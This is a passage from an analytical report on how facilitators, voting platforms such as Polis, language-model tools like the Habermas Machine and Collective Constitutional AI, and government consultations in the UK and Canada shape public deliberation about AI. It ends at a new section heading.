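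In the third group, a man soon proposed a way of working. Some of the others frowned or leaned away, but nobody objected, and the group kept to his plan. He took 31 per cent of the speaking time, when an equal share would have been 20. The others made a woman the scribe after he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting, and she used the template to decide when the group could move on to the next topic. The two of them were doing a facilitator's work, but no one had trained them or told them to be fair. The group stopped after an hour and three-quarters of its three hours, leaving several topics unfinished, and its members were less satisfied with the outcome than those in the other groups.

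The same trial also shows the limits of facilitation. Speaking time was about as uneven in the groups with facilitators as in those without, and in all three groups the two people who spoke least were women. With so few participants, this could be chance, but it fits other evidence. Democratic Audit's *Why facilitators are necessary to ensure high-quality public deliberation in citizens’ assemblies* (2018) notes that men often spoke more than women in the British Columbia assembly, even though its facilitators tried to include everyone. A 2012 experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker found that women spoke substantially less than men, except in groups with many women or groups with few women that had to decide unanimously.

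These findings support active facilitation, since a facilitator who only keeps time will leave such gaps in place. On a panel about AI, the most confident speakers are likely to be those who already use the technology at work, and they will take up much of the discussion if the facilitator never interrupts them.

### The facilitator's dilemma

The political theorist Alfred Moore described the facilitator's dilemma in 2012, calling the job "following from the front". Good deliberation is supposed to come freely from the participants, but it often doesn't happen unless someone creates the conditions for it. A facilitator who holds back risks letting a few people dominate, while one who steps in risks dominating the group herself.

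If a panel member keeps saying, falsely, that the city's chatbot stores everything residents type, a facilitator who corrects him takes a position on the facts, and the other members may start looking to her for answers. If she says nothing, the group may recommend fixing a problem that doesn't exist. Calling an expert back is usually the best solution, but the expert may have left.

Professional guidance deals with the dilemma by separating process from content. newDemocracy's *Role of Facilitators* (2020) advises facilitators to focus on the group's process rather than the topic, to bring out differences instead of smoothing them over to keep people happy, and to change their methods when the group needs something else. A facilitator who follows this sensible advice will avoid most of what the partisan moderators did at Yale. But the speaking rule there was purely a matter of process and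 still seems to have affected the vote.

The warning about smoothing over differences may be the hardest to follow. Spada and Vreeland point out that unmoderated groups in laboratories tend to become more extreme, while moderated groups in deliberative polls do not. They suggest that moderators with long training in conflict resolution may prefer agreement and want everyone to enjoy the day, so they unintentionally discourage sharp disagreement. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, a commissioner could receive a report showing more agreement than the members reached, even if nobody intended to mislead.

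Participants value neutrality. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2008 study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak in which participants were more likely to see the procedure as fair when moderators kept their views to themselves. This matters to organisers because people are more likely to accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. Perceived fairness is a limited check on steering, though, because participants notice when a moderator gives an opinion but are much less likely to notice when the moderator leaves an awkward topic for the last ten minutes.

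### Replacing the facilitator with software

Automated moderation could remove the facilitator's opinions altogether. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares it with human moderation in Finland. The researchers invited a random sample of 30,000 people and recruited 671 to discuss drug policy and the price and taxation of fuel. They randomly assigned each person to meet face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on an automatically moderated platform. Everyone received the same briefing and could question experts. The researchers expected people's opinions and knowledge to change by the same amount in all three settings, but their conference abstract reports no results.

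The design helps separate the effect of the moderator from that of the medium, because the two online settings differ mainly in who moderates and the two with human moderators differ mainly in the medium. But a prediction of no difference is hard to confirm. With groups of about ten, each setting would have had only some 22 groups, so a modest effect could go undetected. If human moderators nudged their groups in opposite directions, their effects could also cancel out in the averages. To detect this, the researchers would need to check whether results varied more from group to group under human moderators than under the software.

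Fishkin and Siu, who is also on the team, work at the Stanford lab that built the automated platform used in Meta's forums. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes its use in a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy, with 962 Americans in 104 small groups, and reports that participants rate the platform at least as highly as human moderators. The Swedish study's three power moves can be used to compare the software's decisions with a human moderator's.

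| Decision | With a human facilitator | On Stanford's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks next | The facilitator chooses, within any speaking rules | A queue with time limits, and prompts to people who haven't spoken |
| What the group discusses | The organiser's plan, which the facilitator can loosen | The organiser's list of proposals, with opening arguments for and against each |
| When to move on | The facilitator judges when the group is ready | The software polls the group |

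The software has no stake in the outcome and cannot signal approval of a remark by nodding. It gives the group more control over when to move on than most human facilitators do, because it prompts participants to say whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal. Participants give their conclusions in a questionnaire, whereas some newer AI systems write a statement on the group's behalf.

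Even when software moderates a discussion, the organiser chooses the proposals and the opening arguments, and the software's designers decide what counts as uncivil and how long a turn lasts. A 45-second limit probably suits people who can make a point quickly better than those who need to tell a story or are speaking a second language. Some human facilitators would let a slow speaker finish.

Human facilitators also have to answer to anyone who challenges their decisions. The wolf expert in Sweden changed his facilitator's plan with one sentence. In Snohomish County, where facilitators kept steering members away from data centres, the members who objected eventually got their recommendations printed in an appendix. On an automated platform, they could have complained to one another, but they would have had to find a person at the organising body to get the agenda changed.

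## Online voting platforms and AI models that sort public input

Stanford's automated moderator replaces the person who runs the discussion, but participants still rate proposals that somebody else wrote. Other software lets participants write the statements themselves. Some programs mainly count votes, and others use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the comments and summarize the group's views. Members of a citizens' assembly can also write their own proposals, but an assembly has only a hundred or so members. If software can let thousands of people do the same, the convener loses much of its control over which proposals they consider.

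### How a Polis exercise works

The best-known platform of this kind is Polis, which Colin Megill launched in 2014. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but never talk to one another.

| Step | What happens | What the organiser decides |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | People receive a question and a link | The wording, and who gets the link |
| Seed statements | The first arrivals find a few statements to vote on | Which statements, and how many |
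| Voting and writing | Each person votes agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and can add new ones | Whether people must vote before they write |
| Moderation | Moderators remove some statements | The rules, and each doubtful case |
| Clustering | The software sorts people who vote alike into groups | Little, if the organiser uses the standard method |
| Selection | The software ranks statements by their support across the groups | The cut-off |
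| Report | Staff write up the results | What to put first, and what to leave out |

To group participants, the software builds a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, compresses the grid so that each person becomes a point on a flat map, and people close together on the map form a group. The groups therefore depend on which statements are in the grid. If the moderators remove every statement about job losses, people who disagree only about job losses will end up in the same group.

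Polis can rank statements by group-aware consensus, which estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, illustrate this kind of rule with an example in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans support statement A, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans support statement B. With equal numbers of each, A has more supporters, but it scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so B ranks higher. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also lowers the rank of statements the groups disagree about.

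Running these exercises takes a lot of human work that most participants never see. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues estimate in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) that a thorough analysis of one exercise typically takes dozens of hours and some knowledge of statistics. They also warn that moderators need training so that they don't censor valid topics.

### Collective Constitutional AI

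In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used Polis to ask the public how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two possible responses better fits a written principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Anthropic's employees had written the list of principles, or constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), the non-profit that later vetted the briefings for the industry forum on AI agents, Anthropic tried to replace that list with one from about 1,000 Americans. Few exercises are better documented, because the organisers published their data and a list of their own judgement calls.

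Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. Like most remits on AI, the invitation treated the chatbot's existence as settled. The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months could take part. Pilots without this screen had produced confused and off-topic statements. In the two organisations' joint paper, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so people interested in AI were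 probably over-represented.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 |
| Seed statements | 21 |
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Votes cast | 38,252 |
| Distinct ideas selected | 95 |
| Principles in the public constitution | 75 |

CIP moderated the statements alone, under rules the two organisations had agreed on. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, and those about a product's capabilities instead of its values. In all, it removed about three-quarters of the statements. Many were presumably duplicates or nonsense, but the relevance rule worked much like a remit. Under that rule, CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything, and a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Somebody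 asked to pick rules for a chatbot could reasonably have thought both were in scope. The reason for removing the first is also out of date, since AI agents can now send emails.

To decide how many of the 275 statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They found 95, so they took the public's statements in order of group-aware consensus until they had 95 ideas too. The last statement included had a score of 0.723. Because Polis had found two opinion groups, a statement needed the support of about 85 per cent of each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other. With three groups, the same cut-off would have required nearly 90 per cent of each.

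The cutoff was also not precise to three decimal places. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each, so a typical statement received at most about 140. If the two groups were of similar size, the estimated support in each rested on about 70 votes and could be off by about eight percentage points. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cutoff that chance could have determined which side they fell on.

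The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The changes were small, but some altered the meaning. Participants had written that AI should never control humans, and the researchers turned this ban into a comparison between two answers, in which the model chooses the one "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

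### How much the organisers shaped the public's constitution

Huang and colleagues call the choice of seed statements "an inherently subjective exercise". They also describe several moderation decisions as subjective, along with their choices about which statements to include and how to turn them into principles. They were unsure whether they should have removed duplicates, because doing so gave an idea submitted by dozens of people the same weight as an idea submitted by one.

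Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project thought it unlikely that the 21 seed statements in their online vote had made a material difference, since 275 statements were left after moderation and only the first voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The published lists give some reason for doubt. At least nine of the seeds reappear among the 75 final principles, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. They include being "as helpful to the user as possible" and not endorsing "torture, slavery or cruelty". Participants also had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing their own, so the first arrivals had to vote on every seed. But participants would probably have written similar statements to these nine anyway, and the nine became principles because both opinion groups agreed with them.

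The seeds on contested political values did much worse. One on protecting free speech, one on putting marginalised communities first and a pair on individual liberty against the common good all failed to reach the final list. It would have been hard for the organisers to steer towards a political position under a rule that requires both groups to agree. The same rule favours principles nobody could object to, such as the public constitution's instruction that the model choose the response with "the most good qualities".

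Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public's list of principles alongside Anthropic's own and estimates that they share roughly half their ideas. The public cared more about objectivity and about access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles mostly concern an AI's own goals, its desire for power or the danger it poses to humanity, and the public's list has only a few of these. This difference suggests that the process did not simply reproduce the organisers' views. It may also reflect what people can think of in a few minutes, without a briefing on the risks that AI researchers worry about.

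### What followed

Anthropic trained a small test model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. Anthropic kept the employee-written constitution for Claude, but in 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights, which it credited to the public exercise. One principle is a small result from 38,000 votes, but few public deliberations on AI have led to a change that specific.

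Researchers have since used models for more of the sorting. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that uses two existing collections of comments: reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and survey answers about the principles AI should follow. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more principles, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most central ones in each group. For the survey answers, the method then keeps the summaries closest to the centre of the whole collection, which Bell and colleagues call a soft proxy for consensus.

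In a survey, people preferred the result of Bell and colleagues' method to a constitution that a model had inferred from preferences alone, without the reasons behind them. Bell and colleagues did not compare their method with the 2023 one. Their method includes a step that retains sizeable minority views, and it can use far more comments than a team of moderators could read. But the public does not vote on whether the model's wording is right.

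### The Habermas Machine

A model can also draft the group's conclusion while the group is still at work. In October 2024 Google DeepMind researchers described the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement for a small group on a question such as immigration or the minimum wage:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
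3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The software runs an election on the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that still picks a winner when preferences form a cycle.
5. The group sees the top four drafts, ranks them, and gets the winner back.
6. Each person writes a critique, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were randomly chosen participants, so the result shows a modest advantage over amateurs, and the AI has not yet been tested against professionals. Its revised statements incorporated critics' objections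 instead of simply restating the majority view.

Groups were less divided at the end. When people only read one another's opinions, without a machine-written statement, their views did not converge. This counts in the system's favour, but it also means that the drafts, or the process of responding to them, changed people's minds, and a biased draft might do the same. The group votes only on drafts that the second model predicts it will like.

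The researchers chose the questions and the objective. According to a partial description in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the system aims to maximise the group's endorsement and gives participants no information about the issue. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two criticisms. Volpe objects that Habermas never argued that deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the method of adding up preferences each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

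The system's objective is easy to change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that the system could clarify a disagreement instead, and so produce an agenda for the next discussion. Revel and Pénigaud describe another system, Generative Social Choice, which produces a set of statements rather than one. If it writes five statements for 100 people, the method is designed so that any 20 who share a view get a statement that reflects it. Given the same comments, the first system could produce a paragraph that sounds unanimous and Generative Social Choice could produce five competing positions, so a commissioner who wants to announce public agreement would choose the first.

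### Taiwan

Taiwan's government has used such tools for longer than most. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, helped it use Polis to collect views on how to regulate Uber. In 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Alignment Assemblies, a series of exercises that CIP created that year to see how public input could shape AI.

The ministry held its largest exercise of this kind in March 2024, on how to deal with false content and scams online, many of them made with AI. It sent text messages to about 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for views and volunteers. About 450 volunteers, chosen to resemble the population, then met online in groups of about ten on Stanford's platform. They strongly supported making social media companies check who pays for advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers,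 and Tang has credited the assembly with helping to bring it about.

The open call let people raise problems before anyone wrote the proposals, which participants in Meta's forums could not do. But few people defend scam advertisements, and the government already wanted to act against them. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an assembly can speed up a popular measure than that it can change government policy.

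### Eleven uses of AI in an assembly

Most conveners will probably add AI to an ordinary assembly one piece at a time. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that McKinney has identified eleven possible uses for AI over the course of an assembly.

| Stage | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Groups comments from the public to help set the agenda |
| Learning | Simplifies and summarises the reading; suggests questions for speakers; answers members' questions |
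| Discussion and decision | Runs small groups; measures the quality of discussion; argues the opposing case; combines the results of many groups; drafts consensus statements |
| Follow-up | Explains the results to the wider public |
| Throughout | Translates |

Several uses of AI models could reduce a convener's influence. Generated arguments for the opposing case might supply a perspective missing from a briefing, and suggested questions could help shy members challenge an expert. Using models to summarize material or answer members' questions is riskier, because errors there look like neutral information. Translation carries a less obvious risk. Models handle widely spoken languages better than others, so a global panel could understand some members less well.

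Kelly McBride, who co-led the design of Scotland's Climate Assembly, raised a practical objection to letting AI combine the groups' results. When staff combine them, they can show members their working on a whiteboard or, as at EPFL, a screen. Members can check a model's summary only by comparing it with the original comments, which is the work the model was supposed to save. McBride also asked about models that draft statements: "at what point does the AI become a participant?"

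### AI agents that stand in for people

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago proposed having an AI agent interview a person for a few minutes and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). They want to let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar system and argues that human attention limits the earlier tools, because participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion moves on.

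Anthis and colleagues first asked agents for simulated people to write rules for large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, and 916 of the policies required humans to approve some kinds of action. The researchers learned little about conflict from such quick agreement, so they switched to a budget. They wrote four priorities for each of six topics and had the agents divide 100 per cent among them. On privacy, the four were asking consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data and paying people for their data. A person who wanted the money spent on something else had no way to say so. The open-ended interview therefore fed into a fixed list of options, much like a deliberative poll's.

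A model called the Policy Writer drafted the budget after each round of discussion. In a version of the experiment with 6,000 discussions, the final budget was on average 6.2 points closer to a simulated person's wishes if an agent had represented that person in the discussion. But several other things also changed an agent's influence:

- An instruction to write longer messages added 0.36 points for every ten words.
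- Each step down on a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34 points.
- Stating the person's preferences as numbers added about 2.5 points.
- Speaking fifth instead of first in each round added nearly two points.

Going from the shortest messages to the longest, a difference of about 95 words, would add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all. In the main experiment, which used models from several companies, agents based on one of Anthropic's Claude models had the most influence and those based on Mistral's had the least. An organiser who let people bring their own agents would favour those who had a better model or knew how to instruct it. An organiser who supplied the agents would decide how everyone's agent behaved.

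The researchers also ran the process with 746 people. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Those who joined in were talking to four AI agents, so the study does not show how being represented by an agent compares with a discussion among people. Most said that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent was "steamrolled". Eighty per cent were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues recommend using it to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

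### Whether models weaken the sponsor's frame

Revel and Pénigaud make the best case for letting models read free text. Most policy problems are open-ended, and a model can process whatever people write, so the wording of the question should matter less. At Meta's wearables forum, for example, a free-text box would have let participants object to filming strangers with AI glasses, an objection that the list of proposals left out. Revel has since joined Meta's AI research lab, which does not affect the merits of the argument.

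An AI model that summarises people's answers still follows a prompt. If it is told to summarise how smart glasses could earn the public's trust, it may turn an objection to filming strangers into a request for a brighter recording light. The person who objected will probably never know, whereas anyone can notice that a proposal is missing from a printed list.

In a March 2026 study of whether AI can represent people's voices in deliberation, Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected opinions from about 3,000 people on ten questions and had another 4,500 judge summaries of them. They then tested 18 language models and found that the models persistently under-represented minority positions. They also pointed out that the order in which a model reads the comments can affect its summary. Governments that use AI to summarise consultation responses face the same risks. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier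 work by Taubenfeld and others in which AI agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated.

Predictions about individuals are also imperfect. Ravi and colleagues' system, a training tool for finding consensus, predicts from an interview whether someone will support a policy. It was right 82 per cent of the time, but that average doesn't show which kinds of people it got wrong.

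AI can also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This matters most for a panel about AI, where it would keep out many of the critics, and quotas for age and education would not correct this. An organiser could test for this by mentioning the AI moderator in only half the invitations and comparing who accepts.

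Organisers cannot run a citizens' assembly twice with the same members, but they can test an AI summary by giving the same comments to three models, with prompts written by people who disagree about the issue, and publishing the summaries side by side. Government bodies would have to require this test, and they may not be ready to. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud think AI summaries of public input should not be binding. They compare a model's picture of public opinion to a compass, which can suggest a direction but should not fix the route.

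## Open government consultations on AI

A government can seek the public's views on AI through an open consultation, in which it publishes a list of questions and reads whatever people send back. Thousands can take part, but they select themselves instead of being drawn by lot, hear no experts and never have to answer someone who disagrees.

The convener has no speakers or facilitators to pick, so it influences the result through the documents and the counting.

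| The convener's choice | How it can shape the reported result |
|---|---|
| Questions | People mostly answer what the form asks. Objections that fit no question end up scattered across the answers, where they are hard to count. |
| Preferred option | It tells respondents which answer the government expects, and it draws the detailed questions towards that option. It also gives opponents something to attack. |
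| Deadline | A short one favours organisations with paid staff over volunteers and busy individuals. |
| Coding | Whoever sorts free-text answers into categories decides which answers count as the same view. |
| Reporting | The government chooses whether to give percentages or words such as "many", and which responses to include in the total. |

The UK government stated its preferred option in its consultation on copyright. Canada's government asked open questions about its AI strategy and gave people a month to answer. Each consultation drew more than 11,000 responses.

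### The UK's plan for copyright

Companies train AI models on text, pictures and music, much of it under copyright. In the UK, copying a work generally requires the owner's permission. The previous government consulted on this in 2021 and decided to allow copying for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes AI training. Owners could not have opted out, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). Ministers dropped the plan after intense lobbying from the creative industries, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*.

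A new government tried again with a ten-week consultation that opened on 17 December 2024. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offered four options and set three objectives: creators should control the use of their work and be able to charge for it, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and developers should be open about what they had used. The online shares in this table come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), and the shares that include emails come from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

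| Option | Government's view in December 2024 | Online responses | Online and email responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Leave the law as it is | Prolongs legal uncertainty and fails the objectives | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Require a licence in all cases | Could give creators more control, but makes the UK much less competitive | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Allow data mining for any purpose without permission | Helps developers, but leaves creators without control or pay | 0.5% | No figure, but "very low" |
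| 3: Allow data mining unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency | Preferred, because it balances access and control | 3% | 3% |

The remaining 1.5 per cent of online respondents gave no preference.

In its consultation on copyright and AI, the UK government openly favoured option 3. It called the option "the primary object of this consultation" and gave it eight numbered paragraphs, against two for option 0 and four each for options 1 and 2. Option 3 looked like the natural compromise because it sat between a strict rule and a permissive one. The online form, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, asked people whether they agreed that option 3 was most likely to meet the objectives before it asked which option they preferred. Wilkins (2025), in *UK Government published consultation paper on copyright and artificial intelligence*,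 counted 47 questions, and seven of the first eight were about option 3.

The figures show little sign that this layout swayed respondents towards option 3. The layout probably had more effect on what the government learnt. The government received detailed advice on how an opt-out should work, such as whether it should cover every copy of a song or only the copy that carries the notice. It asked nothing specific about enforcing the existing law against developers who copy without a licence, although many respondents raised this.

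The government had reasons for naming a preference. It argued that legal uncertainty was driving developers to train their models abroad and leaving creators unpaid, and that the courts would take several years to settle the law, if they settled it at all. The EU already had a similar rule. Announcing a plan is also more honest than consulting as if there were none, and people can respond more usefully to a definite proposal. However, the Society of Authors complained that the options and the consultation documents were creating uncertainty and harming the market for licences.

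### How officials counted the British responses

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its website and 1,410 by email. After the consultation closed, it promised that a person would read every one without the help of AI. About 80 officials read them, recording the themes in each answer and whether the respondent was for or against.

Officials first published only the online results, in December 2025. When they added preferences expressed by email, support for option 1 fell from 88 to 81 per cent and support for option 0 rose from 7 to 10 per cent. If both sets of percentages cover all the relevant responses, only about three in ten emails supported option 1, and about as many supported option 0.

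Those two options also overlapped. Many people who chose option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted it enforced, especially by requiring developers to disclose their training data. Someone with that view could reasonably have chosen either option. Together, the two options received 95 per cent of the online responses and 91 per cent of the larger total. These combined figures are safer to quote because they depend less on how people interpreted each option.

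Over 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total by the department's count, used templates that campaigning organisations had circulated. Officials counted each of these responses separately, whereas the moderators of Anthropic's online exercise had removed duplicates. The templates do not explain the result, because even if every response that used one came through the website and backed option 1, about four-fifths of the other online responses would still have backed it.

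The department cautioned that the shares partly reflected the large number of replies from creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or option 3. A commentary in the National Law Review treats the figures as a success for a campaign by rights holders. The country has far more writers, musicians and photographers than companies that train AI models, so developers were bound to be outnumbered in a count of responses.

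For the same reason, the 88 per cent figure is not an estimate of British public opinion. People with no strong view seldom answer 47 questions about copyright, and a random sample might have split quite differently, as the survey that accompanied the GM Nation? debate produced different results from the feedback forms. This is a good reason not to treat a consultation as a vote, but a weaker reason to ignore the responses, because an objection can be right however few people make it. Creators explained that individuals would struggle to opt out for every copy of every work, while several developers said that opting out would become so common that the exception would be useless to them. Ministers needed to know about both concerns.

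### Did the respondents defeat option 3?

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI industry and in other countries' laws.

The consultation responses were only one influence on the outcome. While the consultation was open, copyright and AI became a main topic of debate on a data bill in Parliament. The resulting Act required the government to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report with proposals on transparency, licensing and enforcement, so Parliament set part of the agenda. The opt-out option had also lost the support of many it was supposed to help. OpenAI, for example, worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run. The creative industries had already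 stopped a similar plan under the previous government, so their influence did not depend on this consultation.

They won a veto, but the government did not adopt option 1 either. It feared that some companies would withdraw their models from the UK if models trained abroad had to meet British rules. The law therefore stayed as it was, although ministers had said in 2024 that this "cannot continue" and at most a tenth of respondents had chosen it. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, too, voters who reject the setter's proposal get the fallback, however few of them like it.

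The supporters of option 1 did better than this suggests, since much of what they wanted was existing law. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that commercial AI training in the UK still requires a licence. But the supporters did not get a legal duty on developers to disclose their training material. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for one, and the government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering what role transparency could play. In October the chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee noted in *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister, that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended. Although the government had lost its preferred option, it could still decide when to consult next. The chair also asked when it would launch a promised consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of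 a person's voice or face), which it had planned for the summer.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's government asked the public about its whole national AI strategy and offered no options to choose from. Its industry department put 26 questions online, under eight headings, from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants sent about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each.

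All the questions were open-ended, and nearly all took the growth of AI as given. Ten dealt with adopting AI, commercialising it and building up Canadian AI companies, including one that asked what would help the country's champions to "own the podium". Three came under the heading of safety and public trust. None mentioned job losses, the environment or the use of artists' work in training, and none asked whether Canada should keep AI out of any part of life. Respondents raised the first three of these subjects and may also have raised the last. The department reports calls for caution and strict rules, but not how many people wanted no AI at all.

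The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force, whose members answered the same questions in 32 reports. These reports take up slightly more space in the published summary than the answers from 11,300 members of the public. The members included university researchers, investors, company executives and the head of the First Nations Technology Council. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that could expect to benefit from support for national champions, was one of those advising on safety and trust. The department also used a Cohere model to sort the public's answers. Nothing suggests that Pineau's role or the use of the model altered the findings, but the government could easily have avoided the appearance of a conflict.

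Like the British respondents, the Canadians were self-selected. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 per cent worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. About 4 per cent of those who gave their age were under 25. Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live, accounted for 7.6 per cent of those who gave their organisation's location.

### Four AI models read the answers

The British government took nearly ten months after closing its consultation to publish any shares of responses. The Canadian government released its summary in February 2026, little more than three months after its consultation closed. It used a survey program and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. The department described the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

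The department said the system put at least 90 per cent of responses in the right category. At 90 per cent, it would have misplaced more than 6,000 answers. Where those errors fell matters because models tend to under-represent minority positions. The department consulted outside experts, who suggested ways to look for minority opinions. But *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, criticises the department for not disclosing its prompts, its thresholds or how people reviewed the output.

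The summary gives no percentages for opinions, only phrases such as "many" and "widespread", so it is hard to notice when an objection has been dropped. In the part on scaling up Canadian companies, the department reports that "skepticism runs deep" and that many people warned of an AI bubble. In the conclusion, it describes a "clear" opinion that scaling up champions requires tailored support, mentoring and procurement. Respondents had been asked how to scale up companies, and most had explained how. The conclusion reflects the views of those who doubted the aim only as a preference for "sustainable growth over hype".

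To its credit, the government published the answers themselves, so outsiders could run their own analysis. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports a keyword count in which respondents mentioned ethical harms about as often as economic growth. Counting words is crude, since someone who thinks the harms are exaggerated would use the same words, but the result does fit the department's remark that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism.

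### The boycott and the rival consultation

More than 160 organisations and experts refused to take part. They announced this during the consultation in an open letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The other signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections and Gwendolyn Blue, the scholar who had criticised how World Wide Views presented climate change. The signatories objected to the deadline, to "leading language" in the survey, and to the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force. They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite the survey and reconstitute the task force.

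The Canadian government did not extend the deadline for the public, and later pointed out that the consultation was the largest in the department's history. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa wonders how many more people would have responded given more time, and argues that a short consultation favours those with time and resources.

The signatories then held their own People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026. Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026) gives a deadline of 15 March, which the organisers later extended to 23 March. People could write whatever they liked, with optional questions and guides for different levels of knowledge. Some local groups met to prepare a joint answer. On 30 March the organisers emailed the submissions to the prime minister, two ministers and several parliamentary committees. Their letter had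 275 signatories by then, according to the email, which a participant forwarded to a mailing list (Marita, 2026).

The rival consultation corrected the official survey's two most easily fixed faults by giving people more time and asking, in the words of the organisers' announcement, "whether–and how" Canada should adopt AI. But its organisers also had a view, which they published before the first submission arrived. The full title of the announcement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, ends with "Government Regulation of AI Needed". The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), which published it, had signed the letter. Respondents were also self-selected, and many came from groups that had boycotted the official survey. Together, the two sets of answers give a fuller list of arguments than either does alone, but they do not show how many Canadians hold each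 view.

### Blocking a proposal and setting the agenda

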